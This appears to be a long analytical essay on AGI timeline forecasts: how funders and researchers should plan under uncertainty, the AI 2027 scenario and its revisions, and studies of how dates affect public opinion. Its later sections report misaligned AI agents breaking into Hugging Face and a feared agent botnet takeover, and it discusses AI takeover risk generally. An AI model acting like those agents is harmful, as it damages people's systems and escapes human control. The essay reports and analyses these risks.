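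The post's writer replied that funders should consider the whole distribution, but that doing so takes too much effort for an individual or a small organisation. It is easier for them to aim to solve their part of the problem by a particular year. This works well if different people aim at different years. If they all choose the median, the field as a whole makes the foundation's mistake.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

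The rule needs probabilities, and the experts who could supply them disagree. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that most people shouldn't try to work out which expert is right. He thinks they should have "broad timelines", with probability spread over many years, rather than short or long ones.

One of Ord's reasons is that the experts who disagree are about equally intelligent and well informed, and come from different fields with different evidence. Someone confident in a narrow range of years has to think it very unlikely that any of these experts sees the matter more clearly, when on average that should happen about half the time. His other reason is that many of the experts have broad distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians differed widely, but their distributions overlapped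 a great deal, and Ord thinks averaging the three would be reasonable. He also cites a summary of leading forecasts from the same year, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

Averaging forecasts is a reasonable default for an outsider. It works less well for someone who has evidence the other forecasters lack, as METR's staff did after seeing unpublished data on the pace of work inside Anthropic. It also gives old and new forecasts equal weight. Kokotajlo's distribution has moved several times since 2023 and Erdil's has shifted toward earlier dates, so an average of their 2023 forecasts would now be out of date.

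Ord warns politicians against two ways of misusing a broad distribution. Some will pick whichever date suits them, since experts consider it credible. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others will wait for the uncertainty to go away, but Ord thinks it probably won't until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude, hasty responses will be left.

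### What a slow project loses

After publishing *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival, Ord thought there wasn't time to write another. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to find a publisher and reach readers. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within those five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. If the book was the best option before this discount, it is still the best unless a quicker option was at least 80% as good.

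The discount depends heavily on the forecast. The same book would have lost more than half its value on Kokotajlo's figures at the time, which put the median four years away. Even on Ord's figures, a 12-year project would lose about half its value.

Ord points out that quick projects have another advantage. Fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so a year of direct work may achieve more today. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. Overall, he guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

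Slow projects can more than make up for the discount if they keep growing. In 2009 Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. New research fields can grow in the same way, although founders are more likely to remember the organisations that succeeded than those that failed.

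Late arrival also changes which plans make sense. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, two US presidential terms after the current one, nobody knows who will be in power. By then, a financial crash may have ruined today's leading companies, and American limits on chip exports may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. Ord therefore recommends relying less on the details of today's world and being slower to compromise one's values to please whoever is in charge now.

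He thinks governments and academics should do much more to prepare for early arrival. But he suspects that people who already specialise in making AI go well focus on it too much, and are neglecting work that takes five years or more. He admits it is hard to know how the whole field divides its time.

### Whether early arrival deserves extra weight

Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), written when most people expected AGI to be decades away, compared safety work aimed at AGI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AGI arriving in 20 to 70 years. He thought early arrival might deserve more work than it was getting, even though it was unlikely. People in 2040 could still work on AGI arriving in 2060, but only people working in 2015 and soon afterwards could prepare for AGI arriving in 2025.

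His first model assumes that each doubling of the effort spent on a problem adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra researcher therefore achieves ten times as much on a problem that will get 10 researcher-years in total as on one that will get 100. He collected estimates for the model from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that people could judge 1.5 times as well what work would be useful for it, and that it would receive a tenth as much work in total. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on late arrival.

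His second model assumes that work attracts more work. If an extra project adds 1% to the work done so far, the total stays 1% higher until AGI arrives. The project's value then depends on how much work people have already done, and the median estimate was that they had done three times as much on late arrival as on early arrival. The ratio of early to late value is therefore 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable.

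Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be between the two models, and leaned slightly towards doing more for early arrival. His colleagues' estimates varied so much that the choice of whose to use could reverse the answer. For instance, the lowest estimate of the ratio in total work was 1.4 instead of 10, which would make late arrival the better target in the first model too. Since then, early arrival has come to look much more likely, which raises the value of an extra researcher working on it, but many more people also work on it, which lowers that value. Cotton-Barratt in 2015 and Ord in 2026 could therefore both be right.

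### Forethought's estimates of leverage

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its contributors describe as a rough note, considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development. It compares the impact of work under each timeline, leaving aside how likely each one is.

- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies almost certainly gets there first. Progress afterwards is probably fast, governments have adopted little AI, and no binding international agreement is in place.
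- **End of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but the company may be a new one and China has a substantial chance of being ahead. Society has had a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better.
- **End of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower, and the AI safety field has had two decades to grow.

The note then divides useful work into two kinds. Some work reduces the chance that AI takes control from humanity. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Other work improves that future, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

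People who favour short timelines usually point out that takeover is more likely if AGI arrives early and that fewer people are preparing for it. Forethought accepts both points but adds that a later arrival leaves more time for money, staff and knowledge to grow. Effective altruism has grown by roughly 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be about two to six times larger by 2035 than in 2027.

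Later dates could make the future better or worse. Slower progress after automation would give institutions more warning of problems and more help from AI in solving them. But more years before superintelligence would also leave more time for a war or an engineered pandemic, and increase the chance that an authoritarian government leads in AI. The note gives some reasons why America might lose its lead, mainly that China may come to make its own advanced chips and may be better at expanding industrial production quickly, though one reader objected that it barely explains this.

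Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated how good the future would be if there were no takeover, on a scale where 1 means a nearly ideal future is certain. Each multiplied four probabilities: the chances of avoiding a world in which fewer than 20 people control almost everything, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and those values not going wrong later. For 2035, for example, Mia's figures were 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55, or 0.27.

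| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia is about four times as optimistic as Will about 2035, but the choice between dates depends only on the ratios. On both sets of estimates, the future is worth 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it comes in 2045. (Mia's figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which lowers the 90% to about 75%.)

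A person working on takeover should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. The note finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately can do this. Funders probably can't, because it would be hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. With more time, they could build new organisations and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI researchers. The note concludes that work against takeover has the most leverage if full automation is 2 to 10 years away, with direct work best suited to the early part of that range and money to the later part. Work to improve the future has the most leverage if automation is more than 10 years away.

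The conclusion about takeover is fragile. Forethought says a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on a different day, could easily have shown that the future is worth most if automation comes early. The formula is a more lasting contribution, because people who compare arrival dates by the size of the risk often forget to ask how good the future would be if the risk were avoided.

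The conclusion about improving the future relies mainly on takeover being less likely later, because the contributors weren't sure whether work to improve the future would achieve more or less at later dates. How much this matters depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of takeover falls from 20% for early arrival to 10% for late arrival, the chance of avoiding it rises from 80% to 90%, so late arrival is only about 13% more valuable as a target. If the chance of takeover falls from 60% to 20%, late arrival is twice as valuable. Someone who thinks takeover is unlikely at any date has little reason to follow the recommendation.

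Even large differences in leverage have to be multiplied by the probability of each arrival date, which the note leaves out. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point if AGI arrives in 2027 and by half a point if it arrives in 2035. On Mia's figures, the work has about 1.6 times as much leverage in the 2027 case. But if the researcher thinks arrival in 2035 is twice as likely, 2035 is the better target.

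### Planning for worlds in which alignment succeeds

Some people suggest leaving out the futures in which humanity fails, since plans for what to do afterwards are useless there. One person who took this approach to alignment strategy gave a 70% chance of AGI within 20 years and assumed that unaligned AGI would kill everyone. This person reasoned that in most futures where people survive, they will have gained time, either by agreeing to hold off or by using a limited, partly aligned AI to help negotiate a delay, and thought that more than 80% of successful futures would include at least five extra years gained this way. In a very quick estimate, the person put the median date for AGI in successful futures about 30 years away, much later than the median across all futures.

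The person still thought the work urgent, because there will be extra years only if someone secures them. If everyone planned for a world where others had negotiated a delay, nobody would negotiate one. A commenter also objected to planning for the median of any distribution, writing that a 10% chance that a new pandemic will be extremely lethal is a reason to prepare for more than one outcome.

Another problem is that extra work may make more difference in the scenario where success is less likely. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and the chance of success is 10% if AGI is early and 50% if it is late. AGI then arrives late in five out of six successful futures. But if a project could raise the chance of success by four percentage points in the early case, or by two in the late case, it should focus on the early case.

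Planning for success makes sense for work whose value depends on success. Forethought's formula for improving the future multiplies the improvement by the chance of avoiding takeover, so it gives extra weight to late arrival dates, when that chance is higher. Someone designing institutions for a world with aligned superintelligence should mostly plan for the arrival dates likely to lead to such a world. This approach doesn't suit work on preventing takeover, which aims to change the futures in which humanity would otherwise fail.

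### Brundage and Shulman on whether dates change decisions

All of this assumes that different dates call for different work. Miles Brundage, then working on policy at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that they mostly don't. The useful work he listed included assessing the risks of new systems more rigorously, getting rival developers to coordinate, bringing competent people into companies and governments, and getting serious regulation started. He argued that people should do all of these as soon as possible, whether AGI is 10 or 40 years away, but accepted that the right actions would differ between extremes such as 1 year and 100.

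He drew partly on his own experience. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images, partly because they knew what OpenAI and others were working on. They were right, but knowing this in advance didn't help them prepare much. They still had to examine each system when it appeared, and they couldn't have anticipated some of the risks. After about a decade in AI policy, he could think of few cases in which a more confident forecast would have helped much, beyond showing that AGI deserved to be taken seriously.

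Carl Shulman replied that forecasts matter a great deal for very expensive projects. If a result is useful only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the chance of that doubles the result's expected value. Suppose a foundation is considering a $1 billion project whose result it values at $8 billion if AGI arrives within ten years and at nothing otherwise. If the chance of AGI by then is 10%, the project is worth $0.8 billion and the foundation should turn it down, but if the chance is 20%, the project is worth $1.6 billion and the foundation should pay for it.

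When Brundage asked for examples, Shulman mentioned AI companies, chip production and American political campaigns, each of which could absorb billions of dollars a year. He added that funders compare expensive protection against pandemics, such as better masks and disease detection, with what the same money could do about AI. Brundage thought backing a preferred AI company could still make sense on longer timelines, because it might influence norms and public attitudes. But he said he would probably mention such spending as a prominent counterexample if he were rewriting the post.

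Another comment in the exchange applied the same reasoning to work unrelated to AI. If the median date for AGI is 20 years away, a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important as it would otherwise be. Ord discounts the importance of his book in the same way.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, support Shulman's point. They built a tool to calculate how quickly funders should spend their money on reducing AI risk. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital on it each year, and up to 35% depending partly on when they expect AGI. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% at the time. In most cases the best schedule did 5–15% better than spending only the interest, a fairly modest gain even where the recommended spending rate was much higher.

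Brundage is more convincing about a policy researcher's choices than about a large funder's, because a policy researcher can work on testing standards regardless of when AGI will arrive, while a funder has to decide how much money to keep for later. His exception for extreme cases has also become more important since 2022. Published forecasts now include AI that exceeds top human experts within about a year and AGI that takes another 25 years, and no single plan suits that whole range.

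### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

A bad forecast could misdirect a lot of money if it guides large spending decisions. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, of letting this happen. He believed that the organisation had expected AGI later than it should have and had underestimated the chance of disaster, and that these views had controlled its funding and displaced better ones. He invited people who knew more to prove him wrong.

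Yudkowsky's main example was Cotra's 2020 forecast, which was based on a model the size of a human brain and put the median date for transformative AI 30 years away. He also cited a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of disaster at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him that Cotra and Carlsmith represented the views his own organisation, MIRI, would have to address if it wanted a grant. He wanted to know whether anyone who expected earlier dates and greater danger had controlled substantial amounts of money before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, not whether the staff had tolerated dissent.

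A commenter with some inside knowledge agreed that "~30 year median timelines" and about a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarised the organisation's beliefs around 2020. But they thought these beliefs had little effect on its technical research grants. Funders almost always want to prepare for AGI to arrive earlier and be more dangerous than they expect, because they can have more influence in those cases.

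Another commenter, Buck, went further, saying he thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at AGI arriving in less than 30 years and being more than 10% likely to end in ruin. If the staff had done whatever was best for later dates and lower risk, he said, their grants would have been very different. He quoted Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organisation and wrote in 2016 that AI would probably still be one of its priorities, but not such a high one, if he didn't believe AGI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

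Yudkowsky was unmoved by the 10% estimate. He imagined a ship that has hit an iceberg. As someone tries to get the passengers to the lifeboats, a man in an expensive suit announces that his expert analysis gives a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week. Buck thought the comparison unfair because Open Philanthropy was one of the main organisations acting on the possibility of early AGI.

They also disagreed about how a funder's beliefs affect the people it pays. Yudkowsky suspected that researchers knew which conclusions would please Open Philanthropy, and that the funding process selected people who already agreed with it. The commenter had once worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded. When the commenter asked an Open Philanthropy employee about one of the employee's beliefs, the employee refused to answer, so that researchers wouldn't adapt their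 views to the funder's. The refusal is evidence of good intentions, although grantees could still learn the organisation's views from its published reports.

Yudkowsky thought that these pressures could also help explain why superforecasters hired by a funder had expected so little of AI. A commenter replied that superforecasters expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy's staff did, so a wish to agree with the organisation would have led them to forecast faster progress. Cotra's report had predicted that companies would spend a billion dollars on a single training run in 2025. Two years after the report, superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and expected the record to reach only $300 million by 2050. The commenter thought it simpler to conclude that most of the world had underestimated AI. Yudkowsky answered that the superforecasters might have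 sensed that Open Philanthropy wanted to hear disagreement in favour of later dates and lower risk. He pointed to a contest in which it had offered prizes for essays that might change its views, and said that it had predictably given all the money to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk.

Yudkowsky's charge also covered effective altruists in Oxford, but the evidence about them is against him. On the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, someone described a 2017 exercise in which well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute drew their probability distributions for when AGI would arrive, without seeing each other's. The eight median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, and six of them were 2035 or earlier. Their median was 2034, 17 years after the exercise.

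Private and public forecasts may also have differed. One person recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who advised Open Philanthropy or worked closely with it. The speakers took early AGI seriously but didn't want to say so openly, because they feared others would hear that AI was important and miss that it was dangerous. If this was common, published forecasts are a poor guide to what decision-makers believed. The account also gives some support to Yudkowsky's complaint that the organisation put its reputation behind later dates.

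The planning rule helps separate two questions in this dispute. The first is how Open Philanthropy divided its AI money between early and late arrival. A median forecast of 30 years doesn't show that it neglected early arrival, because a funder can expect AGI in 2050 and still spend most of its money on the chance that AGI comes by 2035. Open Philanthropy's defenders have the better argument on this question, though their argument relies mostly on people's memories. Someone could check it by reviewing the grants made before ChatGPT and working out by what date each would have had to produce results.

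Yudkowsky's suspicion is more plausible when applied to how much Open Philanthropy spent on AI in total. Karnofsky's own statement shows that the probability of early arrival affected how high a priority AI was. By Shulman's reasoning, raising that probability from 10% to 30% would have justified paying three times as much for results that mattered only if AGI came early. Cook and Corlouer also thought that funders were spending too slowly in 2022. But a late forecast wasn't the only possible reason for slow spending. The commenter with inside knowledge remembered few projects in 2020 that were ready for funding and aimed at persuading the public that AGI might come sooner or be more dangerous. More money would not have helped much until someone was ready to start such projects.

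## Dates in public argument and the cost of missed forecasts

A funder can plan around a probability distribution, but the public usually hears a single year. The best-known example is in the title of *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. Within nine months, newspapers were reporting that they had pushed the date back. Critics then used the later dates to dismiss the whole scenario, including its warning that AGI would be dangerous, which didn't depend on the year. By November 2026, Kokotajlo's group had brought the date forward again, roughly to his own estimate at the time the scenario came out.

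### What *AI 2027* predicted

Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence exists by early 2028. The American government draws the leading companies into a role like that of defence contractors, while China steals the weights of the best American model and nearly keeps pace. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (roughly, "The AI expert who made a grim prediction"), a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* article, describes one possible ending in which AI wipes out humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

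Alexander introduced the scenario by pointing to Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 Kokotajlo had published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years, and Alexander thought it read like a basically reasonable history of the first four. He also listed some mistakes, such as Kokotajlo's prediction that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, which happened in 2022. Vice President JD Vance referred to the new scenario in an interview in May 2025.

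The group had started the first draft in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027. He moved it to 2028 two months before publication, and Lifland's median at publication was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They still considered 2027, the year in the title, the most likely. Alexander subtitled his announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

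Lifland explained the approach behind AI 2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). On the main questions, such as when AGI would arrive and whether it would be misaligned, he and his co-authors tried to write down what they thought most likely, though he allowed that people could debate whether that meant the median or the mode. They then had to invent many details that they knew were individually unlikely. He thought they had given the AIs' particular goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

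A detailed scenario like *AI 2027* will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. If it makes five independent choices and each has a 40% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 1%. Lifland and his critics therefore agree that events were very unlikely to follow the scenario exactly. The title is a bigger problem than the details, because few readers will realize that its year is the mode, or single most likely year, of a skewed distribution. A title based on Lifland's median would have been *AI 2031*.

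### How far the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project's post gives a history of both men's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. The group uses a demanding definition of AGI, which is AI that matches top human experts.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No figure recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
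| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo's figure for 2018 is a rough reconstruction from a Metaculus forecast in which he gave machines a 30% chance of matching human intelligence by 2040.

The change that made the news was small compared with earlier ones. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo pushed his median back by about two and a half years, and Lifland pushed his back by about three and a half. Over the previous four years, Lifland had brought his forward by 29 years.

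Lifland lengthened his forecast in July 2025 after the group corrected errors in its model and new evidence suggested that AI tools could slow programmers down. In November Kokotajlo wrote that events seemed to be moving "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". According to HotNews.ro, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, said that many people had lengthened their timelines over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. He expected inertia in the real world to delay any complete change in society.

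The press made the change look larger than it was. HotNews.ro, following the *Guardian*, reported that the group now expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and that its new horizon for superintelligence was 2034. The AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had compared the *most likely* year in the old forecast with a different statistic from a new model, the date it produced when every input was set to its median. The newspapers had also presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, although the default settings on the model's website were Lifland's.

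The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It switched the website to Kokotajlo's settings and added a paragraph on uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. A reader suggested that forecasters who speak to the press should agree on fixed meanings for words such as "likely". This might make the text of articles clearer, but headline writers would still want a specific year.

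### How Marcus and Krishnan used the delay

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models will lead to AGI, told readers in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that they could now "rest more easily". When *AI 2027* came out, he had called it fiction rather than science, and close to marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic because it helped persuade investors that AGI was imminent. He now wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, "and never was", and that the United States had built its AI policy and much of its economy around a myth.

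Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, also noticed the change. Marcus says Krishnan was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods".

Kokotajlo's revision doesn't support most of what Marcus concluded from it. Marcus was right that Kokotajlo no longer thought AGI more likely than not this decade, but in the forecast that Ord analysed a few months later, Kokotajlo still gave it a 28% chance of arriving before the end of Trump's term. Marcus may have other reasons for thinking the chance is close to zero, such as his doubts about language models, but Kokotajlo's forecast doesn't support that conclusion. A delay of two or three years also gives people little reason to relax if preparation takes ten or fifteen.

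Marcus and Krishnan have a better case against officials who treated 2027 as a fixed date. If a government chose a policy because it expected AGI in 2027, it should reconsider when the people who supplied the date change their minds. A government that did this would have relaxed its policy in January 2026 and reversed itself in November, when Kokotajlo's group moved its forecast earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. A policy that would also make sense if AGI came in 2035 wouldn't have needed either change.

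The AI Futures Project replied that its main beliefs hadn't changed since April 2025. It still thought that people would eventually build AGI and superintelligence, that this might happen soon, and that the world should prepare for that possibility. It also said that it had never been confident about any particular year.

### Crying wolf

If people who worry about AI keep predicting AGI too early, the public may stop listening before the danger arrives. Missed forecasts can discredit the argument that AGI would be dangerous, even if that argument doesn't depend on a date.

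When a forecaster misses a date, it is partly reasonable for listeners to doubt their arguments about alignment too. Most people can't check those arguments for themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust. Alexander offered Kokotajlo's successful forecast from 2021 as a reason to take the new one seriously. By the same reasoning, a missed date is a reason to doubt a forecaster, including on subjects where nobody has yet tested their judgement.

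The more confident a forecaster was, the more a listener should doubt them after a missed date. Suppose a listener trusts two people equally. One gives AGI a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029, as Kokotajlo did, and the other is a sceptic who gives it 3%. The forecaster therefore thinks it 72% likely that the date will pass without AGI, and the sceptic thinks it 97% likely. If it does, the listener's trust in the forecaster should fall from 50% to about 43%, or 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.97). If the forecaster had been 90% sure of AGI by then, it should fall to about 9%.

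Someone who heard "AGI in 2027" as a firm prediction will revise their view more than someone who heard it as uncertain, although Kokotajlo never claimed enough confidence to justify the larger revision. The press reports got the figures wrong and therefore also exposed the group to being judged on a claim it hadn't made.

Defenders of the field often reply that few people in it ever claimed to be certain. This is true of the AI Futures Project, whose published distribution has always had a long tail, but less so of company heads. Early in 2025, for example, Amodei was almost certain of a date no later than 2030. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines an earlier date that his company has given and predicts that it will be clearly wrong by mid-2027. It also notes that Anthropic's confidence is unclear, since some statements, such as "we expect",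 suggest a probability above 50%, while others sound different.

If that date passes, the public may not distinguish Anthropic's forecast from those of people who gave wider ranges. Cautious researchers can lose credibility because of an executive's prediction, and they can do little about it except state their own probabilities and say in advance what would follow if the date passed.

Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. In November 2026, he worried that some people were overreacting to the latest forecasts by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. His test for plans also works for public messages. A campaign that tells people to act because of 2027 fails because it has no fallback if the crucial events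 don't happen that year, but a campaign can pass by saying that AGI could come in 2027 or much later and asking for measures that would help in both cases.

### Whether forecasters should hold back

A researcher who privately expects AGI in 2028 and tells the public only that it may come this century avoids a missed date but withholds what listeners most need in order to plan. If the researcher is right, nobody will have prepared, and people will reasonably ask why the experts kept quiet. The speakers at the confidential talk in 2018 kept quiet about early AGI, which may have avoided some hype but also left outsiders with public forecasts with later dates than some insiders expected.

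The same question arises for people who think AGI is far off. Ruthenis's warning about research on AI architectures applies to them, because explaining exactly what language models lack may tell companies what to build next. Those who worry about AI may also expect critics to treat any later date as permission to ignore the problem, as Marcus nearly did when he told readers to rest more easily.

Ord advises outsiders to give weight to all the credible experts, which works only if experts publish their views whether they expect AGI early or late. If those who expect early AGI publish their reasons and those who expect late AGI keep theirs private, anyone who averages the published forecasts will get a date that is too early. When that date passes without AGI, the experts who kept their reasons private will lose credibility over a forecast they doubted.

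Marcus, a sceptic, similarly complains that popular technology podcasts promoted *AI 2027* and wouldn't let him reply. This is only his account, but an audience that hears only one side can't tell how much experts disagree.

A forecaster can reduce the conflict by giving a date without detailing the technical reasons for it. For example, they might say they expect AGI around 2060 because they think a crucial idea is missing, without saying what it might be. Outsiders then can't check the reasoning, so they have to rely even more on the forecaster's record. But this does less harm than suppressing the date. Kokotajlo's group published its later forecasts along with its reasons and drew hostile headlines for it. When the group returned to earlier dates in November 2026, the change was easier to trust because the group had shown that it would report evidence pointing either way.

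### Researchers who stayed worried

Longer timelines don't seem to have reassured the best-known people in the field. MIT Technology Review included interviews with them in a package of stories called "Hype Correction". The interviewer's announcement, Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, along with Russell, Toner and Kokotajlo, and says the conversations were about "why they're still worried".

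Russell's asteroid argument gives one reason to remain concerned after hearing that AGI will take longer. Kokotajlo had little reason to be reassured, since his median had moved by only two or three years. The interviews are weak evidence about the field as a whole, though, because the magazine chose people already known for their concern. Anyone who had stopped worrying when the dates moved would be less likely to be interviewed as a "doomer".

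### Whether dates move the public

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether an earlier date alarms people more. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract of their article in *The Journal of Politics*. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in AI and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The texts gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no timeline.

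Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and rated several policies. Earlier predicted dates generally didn't make them more concerned about losing jobs, and didn't increase their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a prediction, they found more concern about unemployment than in the group that hadn't read one, but no more support for any policy.

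UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that 2060 was the only date that significantly increased worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a warning of imminent disruption. The same article also reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result or with the abstract. The blogger who replaced "AGI in X years" with "in your lifetime" had reached a similar conclusion from a few conversations.

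Neither account gives the size of the effects, so it is unclear how much more worried the 2060 group was. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a simple comparison between two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.11 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). The experiment would almost certainly have detected a large effect of early dates, but it might have missed a small one. The 2060 result also doesn't prove that a late date worries people more than an early one, since two effects can be nearly the same size even if only one is statistically significant.

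The experiment concerned jobs, and people might react differently to a date for human extinction. It also used a single short text, whereas those who say that forecasts won over sceptics and officials were mostly describing longer arguments with people who already followed the subject. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that an earlier year in a headline will by itself produce public demand for regulation. Menon and Zhang note that earlier research on other risks also found that making a danger feel closer doesn't necessarily increase support for policies against it.

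The experiment also did not test what happens after a prediction fails. Researchers could now test this by asking whether participants who read that AI might take over many professions in 2026 trust experts on AI less than those who were given the date 2030 or 2060.

Studies of other messages suggest that concrete harms persuade people better than distant catastrophes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and partly because they underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. This exponential growth bias would also make early dates for AGI hard to believe. In a test with 1,063 participants, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

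The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gave campaigners a concrete event to use. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservative and liberal Americans used dials to show their reactions to messages about AI risk. In the first round, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script told the story of the break-in instead. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and Engagious reports that the new script had a sizeable effect.

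Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising. The groups were small and several things changed at once, so nobody can tell how much the break-in contributed. In the first round, participants supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wants those policies may therefore gain little by predicting when catastrophe will come, and could lose credibility if the prediction fails.

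### Dates in the 2026 calls to slow down

The heads of AI companies began asking for a slower pace in autumn 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support.

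Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

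If AGI were decades away, Amodei's first reason would lose most of its force, because AI could not be about to take over its own development. His second would partly survive, because a swarm of agents could do great damage without matching people at most cognitive work, and evaluators inside the companies would still be useful for spotting one. His "6 to 12 months" also sets a date, since it runs out in September 2027. He offered it as a worry about what could happen, but people may remember it as a prediction.

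Amodei wrote that if slowing down gained "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, and people used the time to improve alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 an open letter asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He thinks that idea made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

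Like Hanson's case for waiting, this argument is based on the claim that time is worth more once researchers have the right systems to study. It also assumes that today's systems are the right ones. If AGI arrives in 2060 with a new design, as Byrnes thinks possible, a year or two spent studying the models of 2026 might achieve as little as Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have.

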